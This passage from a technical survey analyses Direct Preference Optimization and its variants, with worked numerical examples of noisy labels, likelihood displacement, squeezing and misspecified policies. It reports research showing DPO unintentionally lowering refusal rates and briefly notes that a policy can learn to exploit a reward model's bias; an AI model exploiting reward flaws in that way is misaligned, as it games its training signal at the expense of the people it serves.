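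Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, distinguish three sources of error: too few comparisons, a model too limited to represent the right rewards, and preferences that don't fit any set of rewards. More data reduces only the first, the sampling error.

Whether preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model can be tested on three responses at a time. If the preferences fit, the log-odds of preferring the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first add up to zero. Suppose 99% of raters prefer a good answer to its misspelt copy, and 90% prefer each version to a typical answer. The sum is then 4.6, so no rewards can reproduce all three percentages, however large the language model.

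DPO has to compromise, and the compromise depends on the mix of comparisons. With equally many votes on each of the three pairs, the best fit implies that 82% of raters prefer the misspelt copy to the typical answer, instead of the true 90%, and that 91% prefer the correct version to the copy, instead of 99%. If the data contain only the comparison between the two good versions, DPO fits the 99% and lowers the copy's probability much further.

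Wills and colleagues prove that when the DPO loss is close to its minimum, the policy makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other than it was under the reference policy, for most pairs. This measure of accuracy ignores how far the ratio moves, so a margin of 10 between the 9 and the 8 scores no worse than the correct margin of 1. Their bounds for finite samples assume that the model's scores stay within a fixed range. Ordinary DPO doesn't enforce such a range, so the bounds don't cover margins that keep growing.

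Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, estimate how much data wrong labels cost. They assume that each label has the same known probability ε of having been flipped. For a simple class of policies with d parameters and n comparisons, their corrected version of DPO has an error of order

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε)

Collecting four times as many comparisons halves this bound. If 20% of labels are flipped, it takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons to match the bound for clean data, and 25 times as many if 40% are flipped. The bound is not very informative for a model with far more parameters than comparisons. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse training that stops after a finite number of steps, which is closer to practice. They also find that noise makes DPO and related methods generalise less well.

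The effect of flipped labels on a good rejected response depends on the number of votes per pair. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that, with enough votes, the best margin is the log-odds of the noisy votes. If 20% of votes are flipped at random, the 9's share of votes against the 8 drops from 73% to 64%, and the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.57. Against the 1, the 9's margin shrinks from 8 to about 1.4. With many votes per pair, random noise makes DPO's margins too small, especially against bad responses. With one vote per pair, DPO still widens the margin without limit, and about a third of the votes now favour the 8 over the 9.

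### IPO's fixed target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a method called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability of being preferred instead of its log-odds. Since a probability cannot exceed one, even a unanimous preference gives the policy only a limited incentive. The loss for one pair is

( log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] − 1/(2τ) )²

The setting τ works like β, so a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. The loss is lowest when the log-ratio between the two responses has changed by 1/(2τ), and any further change raises the loss. If a share p of raters prefers the first response, the best change is (2p − 1)/(2τ).

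In IPO, a single label always produces the full change of 1/(2τ). With τ at 0.5, the change is 1, which happens to be right for the responses with rewards of 9 and 8. With τ at 0.1, the change is 5, and the probability of the response with a reward of 8 falls to 0.006, while the response with a reward of 3 stays at 0.049. The target would be the same if the rejected response had a reward of 1 instead of 8. IPO therefore limits how far the probability of a good rejected response falls, but the limit doesn't depend on how good the response is.

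*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's target controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not how far each moves from the reference policy. With too few pairs, many policies meet the targets equally well.

IPO treats a good response much better when the data include representative opponents. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give the optimum for unlimited comparisons between responses drawn independently from one source:

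π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(win rate of y against the source / τ)

If the source is the reference policy, a widely preferred response gets a large boost even if it often loses to the best one. In the four-response example, the win rates are 77%, 63%, 28% and 12%. With τ at 0.1, the probabilities become 0.80, 0.20, 0.004 and 0.001. The response scored 8 loses some probability to the one scored 9 but stays far above the one scored 3.

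The result depends on where the pairs come from. If they come from the policy under training, as in the online version that Calandriello and colleagues describe, the 8 is mostly compared with the 9, and its probability settles at about 0.09 instead of 0.20. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of this effect for IPO. Under certain conditions on the preferences, sampling better responses more often widens the gaps between the probabilities of good responses.

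If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the choice of sample doesn't change how IPO ranks the responses. Chen and colleagues prove that for some other preferences with a consistent order from best to worst, the choice of sample can put the best response in any position except last. They also show that repeated rounds of training can collapse the policy onto a few responses if each round samples heavily from the latest policy and updates it aggressively.

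If votes are unlimited and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's optimum does not depend on how often raters compare each pair, provided the pairs link all the responses. Calandriello and colleagues show that the reward optimum is also a stationary point for online DPO.

### Label smoothing

Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO) keeps the DPO loss but treats each label as possibly wrong. Its loss for one pair with margin m is

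−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The setting ε is the assumed probability that a label is wrong. The second term penalises large margins, so the loss is lowest at m = log[(1 − ε)/ε]. This margin is 2.2 when ε is 0.1, 1.4 when ε is 0.2, and 1 when ε is 0.27. A margin of 1 is correct for the responses scored 9 and 8.

Like IPO's target, this limit is the same for every pair. An ε of 0.27 suits a reward gap of 1 but also stops the margin at 1 when the gap is 8. And if the data already contain conflicting votes, smoothing shrinks the margins a second time. Chowdhury and colleagues object to this bias and propose a corrected loss, robust DPO (rDPO):

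[ −(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. This suits a researcher with many votes, but rDPO is worse than plain DPO for a good response that was rejected in its only comparison. Because of the changed sign, the rDPO loss falls without limit as the margin grows. At a margin of 10, DPO's gradient weight has almost vanished, while rDPO's is still about 0.125 with ε at 0.1. Correcting for flipped labels restores the margin that clean labels would produce, which is infinite when there is only one label.

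The next table compares where one vote for the 9 over the 8 leads if training continues to the minimum of each loss.

| Method | Final margin | Reward 9 | Reward 8 | Reward 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO or rDPO | No limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 5 | 0.896 | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.643 | 0.071 | 0.143 |
| IPO, τ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.459 | 0.169 | 0.186 |
| Reward optimum | 1 | 0.730 | 0.269 | 0.001 |

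At these settings of IPO and cDPO, the 8 ends up less likely than the 3, because a finite target limits the harm from one label but doesn't add the missing comparisons with other responses. A target below about 0.8 would keep the 8 more likely, but only because it is already 1.5 times as likely as the 3 under the reference policy, and training would still narrow that lead.

### Sorting pairs into clean, flipped and tied

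IPO and cDPO treat all pairs alike. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) tries to identify which labels are reliable during training. Its method, posterior label correction, gives each pair three weights, one each for a clean label, a flipped label and a tie. It calculates these weights from the policy's own margins, so it needs no extra votes or reward model.

For each pair, the method subtracts the recent average margin from the pair's margin m and divides by the recent standard deviation. The result, z, shows how the pair compares with others in the same stage of training. The three scores are

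- clean: a + z/k
- flipped: b − z/k
- tied: c − |z|/j

The constants a, b and c set the starting balance, while k and j set how strongly z affects the scores. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which mix three losses: the usual −log σ(m) for a clean label, −log σ(−m) for a flipped one and log(1 + e^|m|) for a tie. The tie loss is lowest at a margin of zero. Training starts with plain DPO, and the correction later becomes stronger for pairs where one weight dominates.

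The flipped loss works like label smoothing with a separate ε for each pair. If the policy is slow to learn that the 9 beats the 8, the pair's margin falls below the average, and the method reduces or reverses the downward push on the 8. This can happen even when the margin agrees with the label. For example, if the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 1 has a z of −1. With equal starting constants and k at 1, its flipped weight is over seven times its clean weight. This helps a good rejected response, but it would also help a bad one whose margin was slow to grow.

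If the policy easily learns that the 9 is better, z is high and PLC-DPO treats the label as clean. It then gives the 8 almost no protection, because it is designed to detect unreliable labels and this label is correct.

Cho, Ahn and Yun measured win rates against DPO in 57 combinations of training dataset, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO averaged 60.5%, and the next-best method, which they call rDPO, averaged 55.5%. In their list of baselines, they cite a paper on correcting for length as the source of rDPO, so it may not be the loss function from Chowdhury and colleagues.

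The gain varied widely between datasets. PLC-DPO averaged 60.7% on UltraFeedback, just ahead of the noise-filtering method ROPO at 59.6%. On HH-Golden it reached 74.3%, behind rDPO's 78.9%. On the other two datasets it scored 50.6% and 50.2%, about level with DPO. It leads the overall average because it did well on both UltraFeedback and HH-Golden, while its closest rivals each did well on only one.

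None of these scores measures whether good rejected responses kept their probability, though a test with artificial ties comes closer. Cho, Ahn and Yun replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, so the rejected response in each new pair was as good as the preferred one. PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% without added ties to 68.5% when ties replaced 30% of the pairs.

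Correcting flips seems to matter more than recognising ties. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the flipped option lowered the average win rate on four benchmarks from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tied option lowered it only to 57.6%. The tied weight is also small, averaging 0.081 when raters were unanimous and 0.100 when most of them called a tie, on a separate dataset with several human votes per pair.

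### Whether the policy can detect its own wrong labels

PLC-DPO uses the policy's margins to judge whether labels are correct, but the policy learned those margins from the same labels. This could not work in the four-response example, which has one label and independent logits, because the margin grows whether the label is right or wrong. A wrong label can be detected only if the policy has learned from many similar pairs with the opposite preference, which make the wrong label's margin lag.

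Cho, Ahn and Yun tested this by flipping 20% of the labels. The flipped weight averaged 0.473 on those pairs and 0.197 on the rest. Given a random flipped pair and a random untouched pair, the method gave the flipped pair the higher weight 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It can therefore detect flipped labels, but far from reliably. Because untouched pairs were four times as common, they received about 62% of the total flipped weight. Some of their labels were probably wrong to begin with, so not all of that weight was misplaced.

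Extending the initial DPO phase from 7% to 30% of training barely changed detection, which rose from 73.1% to 73.4%, and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. The length of this phase should matter much more if the method merely amplified its own early guesses. On 8,000 held-out pairs with no added flips, the flipped weight also predicted where a separate reward model disagreed with the label, scoring 78% on the same scale. But that reward model comes from the same Skywork family as the judge in the main benchmarks. Agreement with it may help explain the high win rates, but it doesn't show that people would agree too.

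Detection was weaker for ties. When Cho, Ahn and Yun applied a policy trained on the original data to pairs with equal scores, the clean weight averaged 0.71, against 0.79 for ordinary pairs. Most of the weight still went towards pushing down a rejected response that was as good as the chosen one. The method worked better when 5% of the training pairs were ties, reducing the net push on tied pairs by a factor of 4.5.

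These tests used random flips and ties, which conflict with the pattern in the rest of the data, whereas a consistent bias would not. If a judge always favours longer answers, good short ones are repeatedly rejected, and the policy learns to favour length from thousands of pairs. The margins on those pairs then grow quickly, and PLC-DPO classes their labels as clean.

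## Policies and judges that generalise from one response to another

In the four-response example, each response had its own logit, so a comparison could affect other responses only through normalisation. A real language model computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, so lowering the probability of one rejected response also changes the probabilities of responses that no rater has compared.

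Write g(y) for ∇ log π(y|x), the direction in which the parameters move to make response y more likely. A small DPO step on one pair changes the log-probability of any response y by an amount proportional to

g(y) · g(w) − g(y) · g(l)

The dot stands for an inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in similar directions. A response whose gradient resembles that of the rejected response tends to become less likely. For the chosen response, the change is proportional to ‖g(w)‖² − g(w) · g(l), which is negative if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is sufficiently longer.

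In the four-response example, the inner product between the gradients of the 9 and the 8 starts at −0.34, so pushing the 8 down helps the 9. In real models the inner product is usually positive. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) calculated the gradients for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback's test set in *DPO-Shift*. The inner product was positive in 71.4% of pairs, so pushing the rejected response down also pushed the chosen one down. In about 18% of pairs, that push alone would lower the chosen response by more than the rejected one.

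This happens partly because many pairs are nearly identical. In one of the paper's examples, both responses are the single word "Female". In another, "Dan got coke out of the cooler" was rejected in favour of a version that adds only "the protagonist" and an article. To counter this, *DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number below one, which raises the chosen response's probability but shrinks the margin.

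Generalisation between responses can lower or raise the probability of a good rejected response. If response C in the stain example loses to A, training may also lower the probability of other wordings of C's advice about oxygen bleach. But if similar advice wins on other prompts, those comparisons may raise C's probability again.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the training loss also falls. For a single pair, they use the log-probability of its chosen response. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

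DPO unlearns a good response when it lowers the probability of a rejected response that has a high reward. This can happen without the chosen response losing probability. In the four-response example, DPO unlearned the response with reward 8 while the response with reward 9 became more likely. A chosen response can also lose probability when the rejected response is bad and should become less likely.

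To show how little displacement requires, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt in each run, with single-token responses. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The models first learned to give the chosen answer by imitation and were then trained with DPO. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

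| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |

When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", probability moved to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, much of the probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. Displacement also occurred without the imitation stage and when IPO replaced DPO.

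The cause is how a language model scores tokens. It turns the text so far into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and takes the inner product of that vector with a stored vector for each token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". This raises the score of any token whose vector points in that direction.

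An invented example with two-number vectors shows how "Yes" can gain probability. The first number measures negation and the second emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −1). Moving the hidden embedding by that amount lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, but raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the probabilities start at 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", two such moves leave "No" at 0.13 and "Yes" at 0.87. With β at 1, the margin between "No" and "Never" has reached 4, so the DPO loss has fallen throughout.

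For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how similar two responses look to the model, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H(w) · H(l) − ‖H(w)‖²

H(w) is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen response, and H(l) is the same sum for the rejected one. The formula has the same form as the condition under which the chosen response's probability falls, but with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts more displacement. The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as freely adjustable and replaces varying coefficients with ones, so the score needed an experimental test.

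They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles and trained a model on each subset. The higher a subset's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, without exception. In low-scoring subsets, the chosen responses gained probability. Neither the number of edits separating the two texts nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted displacement. The score reflects the length of the rejected response as well as similarity. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so pairs with a long rejected response tend to score high.

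### When displacement makes a model less safe

Razin and colleagues' most serious case comes from training models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each prompt from a model that already refused most of the time. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so the rejected response was also what the developers wanted.

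DPO lowered the refusal rate on training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell similarly on unseen prompts. An incentive to be helpful cannot explain these drops, because the training data contained none.

This looks like the most harmful case of unlearning good rejected responses, though pushing down refusals explains only part of it. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal, refusal rates also fell. The similarity of the two responses therefore seems to matter more than whether the rejected one is good. Good rejected responses are still at particular risk when they resemble the chosen response, as when both are refusals.

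Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. This worked better than adding a loss term for imitating the chosen responses. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. The filter mostly removes pairs of the same type, so it protects many good rejected responses by leaving them out of the data. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there.

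### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland described another way for DPO to lower the probability of both responses, which they called the squeezing effect. Pushing down an unlikely response moves probability towards whatever output the model already gave the highest probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reproduced the effect in a simple classifier, which shows that it doesn't depend on a neural network's architecture.

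Training that lowers the probability of an unlikely token can also lower the probabilities of other tokens, because of the gradient of the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. With a step size of 1, the first three logits rise by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09, and the last falls by 0.99. The new probabilities are 0.683, 0.253, 0.062 and 0.002. Only the most likely token has gained probability, and the second and third have together lost about 0.075, far more than the 0.01 that the last token started with.

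If the chosen and rejected tokens are alternatives at the same position, DPO's upward push on the chosen token cancels this effect exactly. The logits of all other tokens do not change, as in the four-response example. Squeezing alone therefore cannot explain the single-token results of Razin and colleagues. Longer responses diverge after a few words, so the model predicts their later tokens in different contexts, where no upward push cancels the downward push on the rejected response.

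Mouiche and Bahi measured the result in Pythia-410M, a small open model, trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The average log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.9 and that of rejected ones by 26.4, while that of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.9. Unrelated responses fell by 27.6, more than the rejected ones. The effect varied widely between models. On the same data, chosen responses fell by 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, they rose by 1.1 in LLaMA-7B.

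Their remedy, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio inside the DPO loss by a gate:

gate = σ(50 · (s − 0.10))

Here s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens. The gate is close to 1 for a response with likely tokens, 0.5 when s is 0.10, and 0.08 when s is 0.05. With the gate, chosen responses in Pythia-410M rose by 1.2 instead of falling by 11.9, and unrelated responses fell by 1.4 instead of 27.6. The margin dropped from 14.5 to 8.5. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, acting as judges, preferred the gated models' answers in 52–69% of comparisons, but the test had only 30 prompts.

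The gate depends on a response's probability rather than its quality, so it may act too late to protect a fluent, good response. A 100-token response whose tokens have an average probability of 0.5 would have to become about 10⁷⁰ times less likely before the gate halved the push. The gate protects an awkward response with unlikely tokens from the start, whether or not the response is good.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

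Guo, Li and Chen (2025) argue in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* that displacement occurs because the DPO loss does not fix the total probability of the compared responses, a problem they call likelihood underdetermination.

Guo and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the DPO loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first raises or lowers each response's probability according to how far its win rate is above or below 50%. The second keeps the implicit rewards of different responses close together and needs no preference labels. Ordinary DPO calculates the second term only for the labelled pairs, though the term could cover every response. Guo and colleagues extend it to the rest by treating all unlabelled responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones.

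If the full version of the loss has an optimum, the ratio of new to old probability there is the same for every unlabelled response. Responses that win more than half of their comparisons end with a higher ratio, and those that win less than half end with a lower one. This stops the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses from falling together. But a good response that lost its only comparison still becomes less probable relative to bad responses that nobody compared.

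Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that the DPO loss doesn't hold the total probability of the chosen and rejected responses steady, because the normalising term Z(x) cancels out. In their example, responses A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. After training on a preference for B over A, both become less likely and C becomes more likely, although C never appeared in the data.

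A language model is always normalised (its probabilities add up to one), as Im and colleagues acknowledge, so their account is better understood as another description of underdetermination. They penalise any change in the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses, after adjusting each for length.

Such a penalty protects the chosen response but not a good rejected one. In the four-response example, the responses scored 9 and 8 start with a combined probability of 0.60. A strong penalty would keep their total at 0.60, although the reward optimum raises it to 0.999. At the correct margin of 1, the 8 would end at 0.161, below the 3 at 0.20. As the margin grew, the probability of the 8 would still approach zero.

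On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalised version raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.7% to 25.0%. DPO lowered the average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by 3.3 points, while the penalised version raised it by 3.0.

Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens account for much of the displacement. DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens by less than 2.5, but the most affected token in a response typically fell by about 10. A large fall in the log-probability of a good rejected response could therefore come from a few words, and another wording of the same answer might keep most of its probability.

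Keeping the chosen responses from becoming less likely does not prevent damage elsewhere. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a length-adjusted DPO loss plus a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. The chosen responses' implicit rewards barely moved, and more than 96% of the margin came from lowering those of the rejected responses. In most of the pairs, the chosen response was a long analytical answer and the rejected one was a shortened version without figures and dates.

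As a side effect, accuracy fell by 30 points on a task that required one of five short labels and by 3.5 points on writing structured commands, but hardly changed on extracting three fields from a text. The preference data covered neither labelling nor extraction, yet only labelling suffered. Yuan suspects that training on long answers hurt labelling because it had the tersest format, but did not isolate the cause. The experiment shows how suppression can spread, but its rejected responses were deliberately poor, so it does not show what happens when the rejected response is good.

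### A policy with too few parameters

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can miss the reward optimum if the policy is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true rewards. This can happen even with unlimited votes on every pair.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter t and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

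(eᵗ, e⁻ᵗ, 1)

At the start t is 0, so each response has a probability of one third. Raising t favours the first response and lowering it favours the second. The third response is the worst of the three, but its probability always stays between theirs, so no value of t can reproduce the true order.

The data match the true preference probabilities exactly, so there is no sampling error. With β set to 1, the result depends only on the number of comparisons for each pair.

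| Training | First (reward 1) | Second (reward 2) | Third (reward 0) | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, 50 comparisons of first with third, 5 of each other pair | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO, 10 comparisons of each pair | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, either dataset | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

In the unbalanced dataset, most comparisons are between the first and third responses, and the first wins 73% of them. The policy can fit that result only by raising t, which lowers the probability of the second response. The second response becomes the least likely, mostly because of comparisons that don't include it, even though raters prefer it to the first 73% of the time and to the third 88% of the time.

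This failure differs from the one in which a single label pushes the margin too far. More votes in the same proportions would not fix it, and IPO also ranks the second response last on the unbalanced data. Changing the mix of pairs is enough to reverse the ranking.

Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to each response's implicit reward during training. These numbers absorb the part of the true rewards that the policy cannot represent. They must satisfy the constraint

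Σ π₀(y) · δ(y) · g(y) = 0

The sum runs over all responses, and the gradients are taken at the reference policy. Under this constraint, RLHF with δ as the reward would leave the parameters at their starting point.

In the example, δ must be equal for the first two responses. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are then the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy represents with t = −0.5, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which δ represents. This sum fits all three preference probabilities exactly, so the number of comparisons no longer matters.

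AuxDPO's repair relies on a linear approximation that is accurate when β is large. With β at 1, the best policy of this form under RLHF has t at about −1 and probabilities of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. AuxDPO moves the policy in that direction, but only about half as far.

The constraint is harder to apply in large models. A batch contains few responses and the model has billions of parameters, so the gradients are usually linearly independent, and only a δ of zero satisfies the constraint exactly. Gopalan and colleagues instead penalise violations within each batch and add a term that keeps δ from vanishing. The benefits in practice may therefore not come from the mechanism described in the theory.

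Those benefits were large in tests. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. The one-parameter policy proves that misspecification can make the best response the least likely, but it doesn't show how often this happens in models with billions of parameters.

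### When sharing information helps

Sharing parameters can also make up for comparisons missing from the data. Suppose the policy in the four-response example has one parameter that multiplies a feature of each response, instead of four separate logits. The table shows the effect of a single comparison, which prefers the response scored 9 to the one scored 8, at a margin of 4. That margin is three more than the reward gap justifies. In the last row the feature is length, with invented lengths of 4, 1, 3 and 2 for the responses scored 9, 8, 3 and 1.

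| What the policy can adjust | Reward 9 | Reward 8 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate logits | 0.834 | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Weight on quality | 0.982 | 0.018 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Weight on length | 0.806 | 0.015 | 0.142 | 0.037 |

The effect of one label depends on which features the policy uses to generalise. If the policy learns from the comparison that quality matters, the 8 stays far more likely than the 3, though no one compared them. At the correct margin of 1, this policy would match the reward optimum exactly. If the policy instead learns that length matters, the 8 becomes less likely than both bad responses.

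Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use a similar argument to show that displacement can be desirable. Their example has three equally likely responses described by two shared features, and the data cover only two of the responses. The published reward weights, 10 and 1, make the unseen response the worst, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. Swapping the weights gives the intended case, with rewards of 1 and 5.5 for the compared responses and 10 for the unseen one. With enough votes and β at 1, DPO then correctly raises the probability of the unseen response from 0.33 to 0.99 and lowers that of the chosen response from 0.33 to 0.01.

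One experiment used 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 shared features. The data contained 10,000 comparisons among 50 of these responses, which did not include the best of the 100. Both DPO and a version of RLHF made the chosen responses less likely on average and the unseen best response more likely.

The next experiment had no shared features. It used 500 responses with random rewards between −10 and 10, and compared only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of both good and bad responses in the unseen half. Without shared features, it had no information to tell the good ones from the bad.

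Independent logits don't fully explain that rise. If the policy starts out uniform, plain gradient steps spread the compared logits apart but keep their sum constant. This raises the total probability of the compared responses and lowers that of the unseen ones, as it did for the 3 and the 1. The rise must therefore depend on something else, such as the starting policy or the optimiser. It is safer to conclude that unseen bad responses become more probable relative to good rejected ones when the model has no shared feature that distinguishes them.

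### Learned judges as preference estimates

A reward model or a judge model also generalises between responses, which can correct for having only one vote per pair. Suppose 100 prompts have one comparison each, and in every pair one answer has the same advantage, worth a reward gap of 1. About 73 of the labels will favour the better answer. A reward model that gives this advantage a single weight will estimate the gap as log(73/27), or 0.99. The 27 contrary votes make this estimate more accurate, whereas DPO with separate logits would use each of them to lower a better answer's probability relative to the worse one without limit.

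Pooling labels removes errors only if they are independent. If the labels share a bias towards long answers, the reward model learns it and applies it to every prompt. Such a bias lowers the probability of a whole kind of good response, whereas random label errors affect only scattered ones. A policy trained on the reward model's scores can also learn to exploit the bias.

DPO's implicit reward also pools information, because the policy shares parameters across responses, but it generalises imperfectly to other datasets. Im and colleagues trained three models with DPO on UltraFeedback and checked how often the implicit reward, adjusted for length, ranked the chosen response first. It did so in 71–81% of evaluation pairs from UltraFeedback, 64–68% from HelpSteer2 and 53–60% from HH-RLHF, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the drop may reflect noisier labels or raters with different tastes.

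These figures compare versions of the implicit reward with one another, so they don't show that an explicit reward model would generalise better. In Song and colleagues' shared-feature experiment, the implicit and explicit rewards were linear in the same features, and both methods favoured the unseen best response. An explicit reward model may therefore have no advantage when the policy generalises from the same features.

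The clearest theoretical difference between RLHF and DPO is whether the reward is bounded. Developers routinely clip or rescale a reward model's output, and Song and colleagues show that this limits how far RLHF can move from the reference policy. If all rewards lie between −R and R, the KL divergence at RLHF's optimum is at most 2R/β, and the relative probability of two responses can change by a factor of at most exp(2R/β). DPO's implicit reward has no such limit, so it can be accurate on typical responses from the reference policy and still be badly wrong on rare ones.

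Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO, calculated on fresh samples from the policy. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. HyPO still scored below RLHF. Song and colleagues hypothesise that explicit reward models may generalise better, but they did not test this.

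## Training on the size of the reward gap

A reward model gives every response a score, so it supplies what DPO's labels leave out: how much better the chosen response is. Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), the loss that NVIDIA's engineers introduced to stop needless unlearning, uses this information. Whereas DPO always pushes for a larger margin, RPO fits the margin m to a target t:

loss = D[m ‖ t], where t = η · (r(w) − r(l))

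Here r is the reward model's score, η (eta) converts the scores into the units of the margin, and D measures distance. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who generalise the method in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, study two distances. One is the squared distance, ½(m − t)². The other, which NVIDIA used for Nemotron-4, turns m and t into preference probabilities and takes the KL divergence between them:

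σ(t) log[σ(t)/σ(m)] + (1 − σ(t)) log[(1 − σ(t))/(1 − σ(m))]

### A push that can change direction

The derivative of the KL version with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − σ(t), so training increases the margin when it is below the target t and shrinks it when it is above. Shrinking the margin raises the probability of the rejected response relative to the chosen one.

For the responses with rewards 9 and 8, setting η to 1 gives a target margin of 1. RPO's derivative is then −0.23 at a margin of 0, zero at 1 and +0.25 at 4. DPO's derivative, σ(m) − 1, is negative at every margin. RPO gives the same derivative when σ(t) equals 1, and Sun and colleagues prove that DPO is RPO with an infinite reward gap for every pair. IPO and cDPO have finite targets, but each uses the same target for every pair.

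Training on a scored pair also has the same effect as averaging DPO's derivative over unlimited votes on that pair. If a share σ(t) of raters picks the chosen response, that average is σ(m) − σ(t), which is also the derivative for the scored pair. It no longer matters which response was recorded as chosen, because swapping the two changes the sign of both m and t. A chance vote for the worse response therefore does no harm, provided the reward model scores the pair correctly.

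The two distances differ in how strongly they correct a reward gap that overshoots its target. With the squared distance, the correction is proportional to the error. With the KL version, it is at most 1 − σ(t), where t is the target gap. This limit is 0.27 for a target of 1 but only 0.0003 for a target of 8. The KL version therefore helps more when a good response narrowly lost than when a widely preferred response lost to a much better one. In the stain example, the gap between answers A and C is 2.4, which limits the correction to 0.08.

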